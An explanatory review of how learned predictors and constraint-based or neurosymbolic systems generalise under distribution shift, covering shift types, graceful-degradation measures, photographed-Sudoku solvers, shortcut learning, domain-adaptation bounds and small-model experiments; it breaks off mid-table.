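# Generalisation under distribution shift: learned pattern-matching compared with constraint-based reasoning

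## What distribution shift and graceful degradation mean

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or design a system and the cases it later has to handle. The term is used in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program's behaviour comes from fitting it to examples. An engineer who wants a program to tell oaks from birches collects a few thousand labelled photographs and lets a fitting procedure adjust the program until its answers match the labels. Such a program, called a learned predictor, can be very accurate on new photographs that resemble the old ones and much less accurate on photographs that do not.

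Constraint-based systems, an older tradition in computing, find or check answers against a specification, which is a list of conditions that an answer must satisfy. Programs that draw up timetables or plan delivery routes often work this way. We might expect such systems to hold up better when circumstances change, since a rule that is true of every case is also true of unfamiliar ones. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, treat this as a hypothesis with some encouraging results behind it, and ask for tests of how far the benefit depends on the encoded knowledge still being valid in the new setting. Holding up better is usually called graceful degradation. The question remains open partly because people use both "shift" and "graceful degradation" to mean several different things.

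### Kinds of shift

Here x is an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, and y is the correct answer to it. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each pair of input and answer occurs. The training distribution produced the examples the system learned from, and the test distribution produces the cases used to score it. Test cases are in-distribution when the two distributions are the same and out-of-distribution when they differ. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in P(x, y) between the old data source and the new one.

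The joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x), where P(x) is how common each input is and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is given that input. Distribution shift can change either factor.

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines covariate shift as a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) credits the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. Suppose the engineer collected her tree photographs in summer and people use the program in January. Bare branches are rare in her examples and common in use, but any given photograph still shows the same kind of tree. The shift would not harm a program that had learned the true relation between photographs and trees.

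In concept shift, the correct answer for the same input changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a change in loan policy. The bank refuses an application in April that it would have approved in March, though every figure on the form is the same. Even a system that captured the old relation between inputs and answers perfectly now gets such cases wrong, whether a person wrote its rules or it learned them.

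Covariate shift and concept shift are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. *Managing dataset shift* also gives an example of covariate shift in which wages rise across the economy and an old model that rates borrowers by income slowly fails. This is covariate shift only if borrowers with a given income are still as likely to repay as before. If prices have risen along with wages, the same salary buys less, and a borrower who earns it may be a worse risk. In that case the correct answer for the same input has changed, and the example is at least partly concept shift. Most real shifts are probably mixtures of the two.

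Prior probability shift, also called label shift, is the easiest kind to repair. The share of each answer changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same. In flu season, for example, more of a clinic's patients have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as before. If the new shares are known, Bayes' theorem gives the correction. Suppose a program assigns a patient a 50% chance of flu, and its examples come from a month in which 10% of visitors had it. In a month in which 30% do, the odds rise by a factor of (0.30/0.70) ÷ (0.10/0.90), or about 3.9, and the corrected chance is about 79%. The program needs no retraining. *Shift Happens* contrasts prior probability shift with concept shift, which is hard to adapt to in general because the relation between input and answer has changed in an unknown way. Using the correction requires knowing which kind of shift has occurred. In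 the setting of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, where the task is to work out how common each class has become, the data alone cannot distinguish prior probability shift from covariate shift, so one or the other has to be assumed.

Many studies also use "shift" for a change in the size or difficulty of the problems. Marra and colleagues, for instance, count as out-of-distribution generalisation the step from adding short numbers to adding long ones, and the step from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. On the definitions above, these are covariate shifts, since the inputs change and the rules do not. But the larger problems also take more steps to solve. The shortest solution to a Tower of Hanoi with three disks has 7 moves, and with ten disks it has 1,023. People who can add well make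 more mistakes on twenty-digit numbers than on two-digit ones because the sums are longer, not because of which examples they saw at school.

When a learned system's accuracy falls on larger problems, the cause is partly that they differ from its training examples and partly that they are harder. One way to separate these causes is to train a second copy of the system on the larger problems. Those it also gets wrong are hard for that kind of system even with training. Large problems test only the second factor in a solver, a program that searches for an answer satisfying a specification, because it has no training examples. For many problems, a solver's search time grows very fast with size, and Marra and colleagues note that this growth can be inherent to the problem.

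The kinds of shift described here are natural differences between the training and test distributions. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from adversarial perturbations, in which somebody deliberately alters an input to cause a mistake.

### A Sudoku read from a photograph

Sudoku can show what is learned and what is stated in each kind of system. The puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits, called the givens, already filled in. The player fills in the rest so that every row, every column and each of the nine three-by-three boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once each. Suppose the puzzle arrives as a photograph with handwritten givens.

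A pure learned predictor would take a photograph of a Sudoku puzzle and output 81 digits. An engineer would train it on many pairs of photographs and completed grids without coding in the rule that a row can't contain two 4s, so it could learn that rule only from the examples. It can fail in at least three ways. It can misread a given because of unfamiliar handwriting or bad light. It can fill in the blanks incorrectly when a puzzle has fewer givens than its training examples. And it can output an illegal grid, with two 4s in the same row, because nothing in the system forbids that.

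The constraint-based route uses 27 written rules, one for each row, column and box, each requiring nine cells to all differ. A general-purpose solver then completes a puzzle in milliseconds, but it needs the givens as numbers in a table. A photograph of a puzzle therefore has to be converted into numbers first, which is the translation step. *Sudoku Assistant* (Berden and Guns) describes a phone app that does this in the usual way. Software cuts the picture into 81 cells, and a neural network estimates the probability that each cell is empty or contains each of the digits 1 to 9. (A neural network is a learned predictor made of many simple units, with adjustable connections that the training procedure sets.)

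Because the constraint-based system contains a learned predictor, new handwriting can hurt it as well. It can also fail when its rules are wrong for the puzzle. Some Sudoku variants require the two long diagonals to contain all nine digits. A solver with only the 27 ordinary rules will fill in such a grid without flagging a problem and may well get it wrong, which is a small example of concept shift. Fixing the solver takes two more rules, whereas a purely learned predictor would need new examples.

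Errors in the translation step also compound. If the network is right about 99% of cells and the solver treats the network's best guess for each as fact, all 81 cells will be right only about 44% of the time (0.99⁸¹), as Berden and Guns point out. Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving*, measured the effect on 3,000 puzzles with an average of 36.2 handwritten givens each. Their network classified 94.75% of the digits correctly. Using the network's best guesses, the solver completed 14.67% of the puzzles correctly, close to the 14% obtained by raising 0.9475 to the power 36.2. With a better network, which classified 99.38% of the digits correctly, the share of correct grids rose to 80.1%. The rules and the solver were the same, so the whole improvement came from classifying the digits more accurately.

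Mulamba and colleagues then gave the solver all nine digit probabilities for each given, and had it look for the grid that obeys every rule and has the highest product of probabilities over the givens. The app of Berden and Guns works on the same principle, and they describe a case in which the network's best guess was 2 for two cells in the same column. If the solver treats both guesses as fact, the puzzle has no solution. The joint method also considers the second-best guesses, finds that one of the cells could plausibly be a 3, and continues solving. With the weaker of the two networks, the method raised the share of correct grids from 14.67% to 92.33%, but took about 0.8 seconds a puzzle instead of 0.01.

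It is better to think of the learned predictor and the constraint-based system as ends of a range. Near the learned end are networks whose training penalises broken rules. Marra and colleagues stress that such a penalty encourages compliance but does not enforce it, so the network may still break a rule on a future input. Next comes a learned predictor with a checker, a program that tests each proposed answer against the specification and rejects the bad ones. Further along are the Sudoku readers with a solver. SATNet, an earlier system that Mulamba and colleagues discuss, is harder to place because it has a solver-like component but learns the constraints themselves from data. Systems that join a neural network to explicit rules or a solver are called neurosymbolic. At the far end, somebody types the puzzle in by hand, so a person still does the translation step.

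Any guarantee that comes with such a system depends on its specification and the symbols it receives. For example, when a puzzle is read from a photograph, a solver can guarantee a legal grid but not that the grid solves the puzzle in the photograph, because the symbols may have been misread.

### What would count as graceful

Neural networks were credited with "graceful degradation" before rule-based systems were. In the 1980s it was one of the attractions of connectionism, a movement in cognitive science that tried to explain thought with networks of simple units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* says that when input is noisy or some units are destroyed, a network still responds appropriately but somewhat less accurately, whereas noise and lost circuitry typically cause catastrophic failure in a classical computer. Symbolic programs owed much of their reputation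 for brittleness to the expert systems of the period, which were built from hand-written rules. Because the connectionist claim was about damage and noise, it is little evidence of how networks handle distribution shift. A network that survives the loss of a tenth of its units may still do badly on photographs taken in a different season from those it was trained on.

Applied to distribution shift, the phrase covers at least four questions, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

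1. How much accuracy does the system lose? The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, the share of cases it gets right before the shift minus the share it gets right after.
2. Is the loss gradual or sudden? Two measurements, one before and one after, cannot settle this. A system that slides from 98% through 90%, 80% and 70% to 60% as the shift grows has the same endpoints as one that stays at 97% until it falls off a cliff.
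3. Are the failures silent? A silent failure is a wrong answer delivered with no sign that it is wrong. The alternative is abstention, in which the system gives no answer, whether because it declines, runs out of time or reports that no solution exists.
4. Does the system recover with little new data? For a learned predictor this is a matter of how many fresh examples it takes to win back the old accuracy. For a constraint-based system it may be a matter of how many rules somebody has to rewrite, which is awkward to put on the same scale.

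The third question needs two further measures. Fidelity is the share of delivered answers, excluding abstentions, that are correct. The violation rate is the share of delivered answers that break at least one stated rule. The violation rate is easy to compute because a checker doesn't need to know the right answer, but it can be misleading because a wrong answer may break no rules. For example, a completed Sudoku may obey all 27 rules and still be the solution to a different puzzle.

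Whether abstention should count as failure depends on the use. Zhang and colleagues' formula for out-of-distribution robustness accepts either the correct answer or "NotKnown" on a shifted input. It also limits how far the new distribution can be from the old one. Both choices seem sensible, but a system that answered "NotKnown" to everything would pass, so any such score must be reported with the number of abstentions.

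### Two invented systems and 100 problems

Consider two made-up systems facing 100 problems before a shift and 100 after it. System A always answers. System B sometimes abstains.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98 | 60 | 80 | 55 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 0 | 15 | 40 |
| Wrong | 2 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Fidelity | 98% | 60% | 94% | 92% |

Which system degrades more gracefully depends on the measure, so an author could honestly favour either one by choosing what to report. After the shift A still solves more problems, 60 against 55, which makes it the better choice for anyone who cares only about accuracy. B has lost fewer points, 25 against 38, and gives 5 wrong answers where A gives 40. When B gives an answer, it is correct about 92% of the time, against 60% for A.

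The accuracy drop can also mislead, because a system that starts with lower accuracy has less room to fall. B started 18 points lower, and a system that was never right would have a drop of zero. Some studies of natural shifts correct for the starting point by using effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's in-distribution accuracy predicts.

The choice between A and B depends on how heavily mistakes are penalised. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. Before the shift, A scores 98 − 2c and B scores 80 − 5c, so A is better whatever c is. After the shift, the scores are 60 − 40c and 55 − 5c, so B is better if c exceeds 1/7. This threshold is low, because in most uses an unnoticed wrong answer does more than a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good. But abstentions usually deserve a penalty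 too, because somebody has to deal with the 40 problems that B hands back. If each abstention loses half a point, B is better only if c exceeds about 0.71.

A learned predictor that reports its confidence can withhold its least confident answers, and a checker can also screen its output, so A and B should not be read as "the learned system" and "the constraint-based system". Suppose 30 of A's 40 wrong answers after the shift break a stated rule. A checker would turn these into abstentions, leaving 60 correct, 30 abstentions and 10 wrong, with a fidelity of 86%. If only one system in a comparison is allowed to abstain, the results partly reflect that difference.

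Constraint-based systems can also fail silently, and Mulamba and colleagues' Sudoku measurements show how much a small design choice matters. For each given digit, they varied how many of the network's guesses the solver could use, from only the most probable to all nine. The version in this table also checks that the solution is unique, since a proper Sudoku has only one. The percentage of wrong grids is 100% minus the other two columns, and fidelity is calculated from the same figures.

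| Guesses allowed per given | Correct grid | No solution | Wrong grid | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7% | 84.6% | 0.7% | 95% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 34.2% | 10.4% | 84% |
| 3 | 77.2% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 77% |
| 4 | 86.3% | 0% | 13.7% | 86% |
| 9 | 92.9% | 0% | 7.1% | 93% |

With one guess per cell, the system is nearly useless but almost never gives a wrong grid, because a misread digit usually clashes with another digit and the solver reports that no solution exists. With three guesses it nearly always finds a legal grid, but more than a fifth of the time that grid is wrong. This is probably because the true digit for some cell in these puzzles ranks fourth or lower, which rules out the right grid but still allows another legal one. Using all nine guesses removes most of these errors, but the system gives no warning of any that remain. The violation rate is zero in every row because the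 solver only returns legal grids. toulbar2's *Visual Sudoku App for Android*, a demonstration of an open-source solver, is also designed to always suggest a valid solution.

These figures come from misreading without distribution shift, because the handwritten digits in the puzzles belong to MNIST, the same standard collection used to train the network. The experiment comes closest to a shift when it uses a deliberately under-trained network, which read only about 88% of the digits correctly. The joint method still raised that share to 98%. This is encouraging, but it may overstate how well the method would handle a real shift. The under-trained network spread its probabilities more evenly over the nine digits, so the true digit was often a close runner-up and the solver could recover it. A network facing unfamiliar handwriting may be both wrong and confident, which would leave the solver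 with much less information for correcting the error.

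## What theory predicts for learned models and for constraints

Two predictors that give the same answers on the training examples get the same training score, however much they differ on other inputs. We can learn quite a lot from theory about how much they can differ, and what changes when a solver with written rules handles part of the task.

### Many predictors fit the same data

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on new data from the training distribution (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

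D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Its equations divide a population into people who can still catch the disease, people who have it and people who have recovered. β is the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D per day, and the case counts determine only that difference. If it is 0.1, the early counts fit both an infection that lasts 2 days with β = 0.6 and one that lasts 20 days with β = 0.15. But the equations predict that about 1.5% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case, and about 30% in the second. In their simulation, the fitted values of β and D depended on the value of D at which the search began.

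The epidemic model's equations are an explicit constraint, stated in advance and exactly right in the simulation. The forecast is still unreliable because the early data don't determine the equations' constants. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists narrow down D using outside knowledge, such as data on how the virus behaves in patients.

They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated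 ones.

Most of the loss in accuracy is common to all 50 copies of the classifier, and less of it comes from differences between seeds. Even a copy two standard deviations above the average would get only about 25% of the pixelated photographs right. D'Amour and colleagues describe retraining with new seeds as a conservative probe, because it reaches only some of the predictors that fit the data. The training procedure may produce classifiers that rely on the same fragile cues every time.

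### Why training picks up shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same small detectors all over a picture. Its architecture acts as a constraint, although nobody wrote that constraint as an explicit rule.

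*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses a simple classifier for photographs of cows and camels. Each photograph has two features: the shape s, which is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and the background b, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier outputs "cow" if w₁s + w₂b is positive.

Suppose first that every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. Then the shape s and the background b are equal in every example, so a classifier that uses only the shape gets every example right, and so does one that uses only the background. The two classifiers disagree on a cow on sand, but we could not find out which one we have from more examples like those in the training set.

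Now suppose that 10% of the animals stand on the other background. The background alone then gives 90% accuracy, and the shape gives 100%. Nagarajan and colleagues show two reasons why training may not discard the background even though the shape is the better predictor.

The first has to do with training time. Training starts with both weights at zero, where every example pulls on them equally. The average pull on w₁ is 1 and the average pull on w₂ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so after one step the background's weight is 80% of the shape's. Later steps correct this very slowly, because each example's pull shrinks as the classifier gets it right by a wider margin. With the exponential loss that Nagarajan and colleagues analyse, w₂ settles near ½ ln(0.9/0.1), about 1.1, while w₁ grows like the logarithm of the training time. The ratio of w₂ to w₁ goes to zero, but halving it requires roughly squaring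 the training time.

The remaining harm in this toy case is modest. Once w₁ is larger than w₂, the classifier gets all four combinations of animal and background right, including the rare ones. It fails only when the background is more extreme than any in training. A very green meadow with b = 5, for example, can cause an error only if w₂ is more than a fifth of w₁. Nagarajan and colleagues tested whether the same effect occurs in neural networks. They took image sets in which an added cue was uninformative and duplicated the images where it agreed with the label, until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. The duplicates contain no new information, yet networks trained on the enlarged sets relied more on the cue.

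The second reason is that real cows vary, and a larger collection contains more odd-looking ones that are hard to classify by shape. Long training pushes a classifier of this kind towards the smallest weights that still put every example clearly on the correct side. Classifying the whole collection by shape takes larger weights than classifying only the few animals on the "wrong" background, because the smaller group has fewer hard cases. The solution with the smallest weights therefore uses the background for the majority and just enough shape to correct the exceptions. Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for the whole collection. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background weight is at least 1 − 2√r. If r is 1/16, the background weight is at least ½, and reversing the background then removes the entire safety margin of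 the examples nearest the boundary.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) traces shortcuts to the same preference for wide margins. Although a perfectly reliable feature was available in its experiments, the model used the shortcut for the examples where it worked and overfitted to the rest. The training loss fell to about 10⁻⁹, so training had not stalled.

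Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that linear classifiers on these simple tasks do not rely on the background when both effects are absent, so shortcuts are not inevitable. The problem is worse when the unreliable cue carries information that nothing else in the input does. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. A doctor's judgement may rest on things the photograph doesn't show, so the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use the ink, and better training on that distribution would make the problem worse.

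### A limit on the error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how badly a yes-or-no classifier can do after a shift. They call the training distribution the source and the new one the target. Let H be the set of predictors that the training procedure chooses from. Leaving out a term for sampling error, every predictor in H satisfies

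target error ≤ source error + ½ (HΔH-divergence) + λ.

The source error is how often the predictor is wrong on the training distribution. λ is the smallest sum of source and target error rates that any single predictor in H achieves. Half the HΔH-divergence is the largest gap, over all pairs of predictors in H, between how often the two disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target. Underspecification therefore enters the bound directly, since two predictors that agree on the source but disagree on the target make the divergence large.

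On the target, a predictor h can be wrong only where the best joint predictor, h*, is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Together, these three facts prove the bound.

The cows and camels example shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose H contains only two predictors, one using shape and one using background, and the shift puts every cow on sand and every camel on grass. The two predictors disagree on 10% of training photographs and on all of the new ones, so half the divergence is 0.9. The shape predictor is right everywhere, so λ is 0. The bound for the background predictor is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, which matches its actual error of 100%. The shape predictor has a bound of 0.9 but makes no errors, so a large divergence does not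 imply that a predictor will fail.

The bound accounts for concept shift through λ. If a bank reverses its policy on 20% of applications while the applications stay the same, the divergence is zero. But any single predictor is wrong about each of those applications either before or after the change, so λ is at least 0.2. λ is also the hardest term to check in practice, because estimating it requires correct answers from the target. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate the divergence without labels, by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. A very flexible H usually makes λ small, but it also contains pairs of predictors that differ only on the unfamiliar inputs, which raises the divergence. For a large neural network, the bound is probably too loose to be of much use as a number.

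A cleverer learning method would still need these assumptions to guarantee success. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no method with labelled source examples and only unlabelled target examples is guaranteed to succeed unless the two input distributions are similar and some predictor in the class does well on both. Both conditions are needed even when the shift is known to be pure covariate shift.

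The all-grass, all-sand training set shows why similarity matters. In one possible world, the correct label depends on the animal's shape, and in another it depends on the background. Both worlds have the same labelled training photographs and the same unlabelled new ones, which all show cows on sand or camels on grass. Within each world, the correct label for a given photograph never changes, and some simple predictor labels every photograph correctly. A learning method receives identical data in both worlds, so it gives identical answers and is wrong in at least one of them.

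In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that in some settings the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related. In some settings, most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are often easy to collect.

These theorems show that source data alone cannot determine the answer on new inputs. The additional information can come from a hand-written rule, a convolutional architecture or a few labelled examples from the target distribution, so the theorems do not favour hand-written rules in particular.

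### A looser bound for language models

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, apply a bound of this family to chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. They measure the shift by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of cases. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the loss on each case lies between 0 and B, their theorem limits the expected test loss to

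training loss + 2B × (total variation) + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of training examples.

Zhao and colleagues call this theorem the foundation for their view that the gap between training and test data governs whether chain of thought works. The theorem is too weak to support that view because it gives only an upper limit. In the reversed cow-and-camel world, the total variation is 0.9, yet the shape predictor makes no mistakes. The limit also becomes uninformative once total variation reaches ½, because the middle term alone then equals B, the worst possible loss. This is partly avoidable, since the factor 2B could be reduced to B for a loss between 0 and B.

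The proof in the paper's appendix also has a gap. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the difference between the training loss and the expected loss, but that inequality applies to a predictor fixed before the sample is drawn, and a trained model is chosen because it does well on that sample. Consider a program that memorises 10,000 training examples and answers everything else wrongly. Its training error is zero, so with no shift and δ = 0.05, the stated formula would limit its error on new cases to about 1.2%. Yet if the possible inputs vastly outnumber the examples, the program is wrong nearly every time.

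The usual repair is to add a term for the flexibility of the class of predictors. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a total-variation bound with such a term. The term grows with the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Another repair is to measure the first term on held-out examples. The part of the proof that deals with the shift is sound, and neither repair changes it.

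Ben-David and colleagues had proved a similar bound in 2010 but considered it impractical. Total variation cannot be estimated reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it counts every difference between them, including differences that would not affect any predictor in the class. They used the HΔH-divergence to address both problems.

According to a second theorem in Zhao and colleagues' appendix, the chance of a correct chain of thought falls exponentially with the task's novelty once that novelty exceeds a threshold. But the proof assumes that each new element multiplies the chance of success by a factor below one, which is nearly the same as assuming the conclusion. The threshold constructed in the proof is zero or below, so it doesn't identify a point where performance starts to decline. The paper's experiments with small models trained from scratch are much better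 evidence than either theorem.

### Far from the training data

Bounds of this kind limit the error but do not describe what a network does on unfamiliar inputs. For ReLU networks, a common type, the architecture partly determines this. Each unit outputs zero when its total input is negative and passes a positive total through unchanged, so the function the network computes is made up of finitely many flat pieces. Any straight line leading away from the data eventually stays within one piece, and from there on the output is a linear function of distance.

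Suppose such a network learns the area of a square from examples with sides between 0 and 10, and fits them almost perfectly. If it has no bends beyond 10 and its slope there is the correct 20, it predicts about 100 + 20 × 90 = 1,900 for a side of 100. The true area is 10,000, which the rule "side times side" gives without any training examples. In a classifier, the same linearity tends to produce high confidence far from the training data, because the gap between the best score and the others usually keeps growing with distance, pushing the reported probability of the top class towards 100%.

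A network can also drift towards a constant guess. If unfamiliar inputs, such as badly blurred photographs, activate the later units only weakly, the output depends mostly on the fixed offsets in the final layer. It is then about the same for every such input, and may be close to the best single guess for the training set, such as the proportions of the classes. This failure is milder because outputs near the class proportions at least indicate uncertainty, and a confidence threshold can turn them into abstentions. Which of these failures occurs depends on the network and on how the input is unfamiliar, for example whether it has been blurred or made larger and larger.

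Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that the failure of neural Sudoku solvers under shift is a "theoretical inevitability". They draw on a result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that prediction with high-dimensional inputs almost always amounts to extrapolation. This result doesn't seem to explain the failure, because in-distribution puzzles would also require extrapolation in that sense, and the same solvers are almost perfect on them. Their other theoretical support is a proof that a network approximating a computable function must be wrong on some inputs, but the proof doesn't establish how common those inputs are.

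### What a sound solver guarantees

A solver is sound if every answer it returns satisfies the specification for the symbols it received. Suppose the translation step got the symbols right, and the specification is right for this case, meaning that any answer satisfying it is correct. Then a sound solver cannot return a wrong answer. So whenever a system delivers a wrong answer, either the translation or the specification was at fault, and

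P(wrong answer delivered) ≤ P(input mistranslated) + P(specification wrong for this case).

A solver can return a wrong answer if its specification contains a false rule or leaves something out. For example, if the specification allows two answers and only one is correct, the solver may return the other. In all other failures, the solver returns no answer.

This is also an upper limit, and a shift can raise both terms. If the translation step is a neural network, the first term is the target error of a learned predictor, so the points above about shortcuts and divergence apply to it.

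| Shift | Learned predictor | System with a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Any part of the mapping from input to answer can fail | Mistranslation rises; unusual cases may expose gaps in the rules |
| Concept shift | Gives the old answers until retrained | Specification is wrong until somebody edits it |
| Prior probability shift | Old proportions bias the answers | Mainly affects translation, for instance if hard-to-read digits become common |
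| Larger or harder problems | More errors, often silent | More symbols to translate, longer searches, more time-outs |

The solver's advantage under a shift should depend on whether the model that translates inputs into constraints loses less accuracy than a model trained on the whole task would. If new Sudokus have fewer givens but familiar handwriting, the digits are no harder to read and the solver handles the change. If the handwriting is new, the solver may have little advantage over a purely learned predictor.

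Kong and colleagues describe a design in which a neural network proposes an answer, a checker tests it, and a solver takes over if the network keeps failing. They prove that every answer the system returns satisfies the constraints, however bad the network is. They call such systems "provably correct", but the proof covers only the constraints as given. For systems that read digits from images, they qualify the claim with "given perceived inputs" and say that the failures move from solving to reading. A learned component is safest when it only determines where the solver searches first, because a shift can then slow the search but cannot make a returned answer wrong.

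### Thirty clues

The size of the translation term depends on how many symbols must be right at once. For example, a network might read each of the 30 clues in a photographed Sudoku independently, and the solver might accept its best guess for each.

| Accuracy per clue | All 30 clues correct | At least one misread |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 97% | 3% |
| 99% | 74% | 26% |
| 95% | 21% | 79% |

A shift that lowers the reader's accuracy per clue from 99.9% to 99%, a drop of less than one percentage point, lowers the whole system's accuracy by 23 points. A system with a perfect solver can therefore lose much more accuracy than the network inside it. The 23-point figure assumes that misreadings are independent. If they cluster, as when one person writes every 7 like a 1, more puzzles are read without error at the same accuracy per clue.

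However, many misreadings can be detected because they make the puzzle unsolvable. The number depends on how redundant the clues are. If the other 29 clues determine the whole grid, any misreading of the thirtieth contradicts them, and the solver reports that no solution exists. If the thirtieth clue is needed, the other 29 allow at least two grids that differ in that cell, so at least one misreading leaves a puzzle that can be solved but gives a wrong solution. Checking that the solution is unique catches some of these cases.

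Mulamba and colleagues' Sudoku results fit this account. When their solver accepted only the network's best guesses, about 99% of its failures came with a warning. If the same held for the bottom row of the table, the system would solve 21% of puzzles, abstain on about 78% and get less than 1% wrong. With 30 clues, the share of failures that came with a warning would probably be somewhat lower, because Mulamba and colleagues' puzzles averaged 36 clues and so had more redundancy. Puzzles with fewer clues might therefore weaken error detection even if each digit is just as easy to read.

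### When the search takes too long

Search time is no obstacle for an ordinary nine-by-nine grid. Kong and colleagues cite a solver that takes about 3 microseconds on a typical puzzle and about 42 on the hardest. But Sudoku generalised to larger grids is NP-complete. A proposed answer is still quick to check, while every known method of finding one can take exponentially long in the worst case.

Suppose a solver needs one second for a problem with 30 items and its time doubles with each further item. It needs about 17 minutes for 40 items and 12 days for 50. With a limit of one hour, it solves every problem of up to 41 items and none of 42 or more, but every failure is a visible timeout. Real problems of the same size differ greatly in difficulty, so the drop in success is usually less sudden. Kong and colleagues cite work on 25-by-25 Sudokus in which a method based on simulated annealing,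 which makes random changes and keeps mostly the helpful ones, succeeded only 30% of the time near a critical level of hardness. Such methods aren't guaranteed to find a solution, so this figure does not show how often a complete solver would time out.

A time-out counts as an abstention only if the rest of the system treats it as one. Many practical systems must return an answer, so when the solver runs out of time they return the best candidate so far or a neural network's guess. The guarantee doesn't cover that answer unless a checker verifies it against the specification.

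## Experiments on models trained from scratch

The companies that build large language models rarely publish their training data, so researchers usually can't tell whether a question that looks new has a near copy in that data. They can avoid this problem by training a small model on data they generated themselves. They then know which cases were not in the training data, and they can change one property of the data while keeping the rest fixed. However, the tasks are artificial and most of the models are tiny.

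### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni popularised this kind of test in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), which introduced SCAN, a small artificial language of commands that a network translates into actions. For example, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. Their recurrent networks, which read one word at a time, got more than 99% of new commands right when the training and test commands were both drawn at random from the whole language. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" only as a one-word command, alongside many longer commands with other verbs. The best of these networks got 1.2% of the longer "jump" commands right. In another test, networks trained on commands of up to 22 actions got at most 20.8% of longer ones right.

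A later training method fixed the problem with new words but not with length. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on many small tasks. Words changed their meanings from task to task, so the network had to infer each meaning from a few examples given with the task. Its error rate was below 1% on the new-word tests but 100% on longer action sequences.

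### Rotating and moving letters

Zhao and colleagues, whose total-variation bound says little about when chain of thought fails, also tested the question in an artificial environment called DataAlchemy. They trained models with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to transform strings of letters. There are two main operations. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. "Move" takes the first letter and puts it at the end. (The paper's formal definition moves letters the other way, but its worked examples do this.)

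For example, rotating APPLE gives NCCYR, and moving NCCYR then gives CCYRN. The prompt contains the string and the names of the two operations. The model writes the intermediate string, the name of the remaining operation and the final answer. Most of the experiments used four-letter strings, of which there are 26⁴, or 456,976.

The models got everything exactly right on chains of operations that were in the training data, but they almost always failed on new chains, in ways that depended on the chain.

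| Chains in training | Chain in test | Intermediate string | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–rotate | rotate–rotate | Right | Right |
| move–move, rotate–move, move–rotate | rotate–rotate | Right | Right in 0.01% of cases |
| rotate–move | move–rotate | Wrong | Right |

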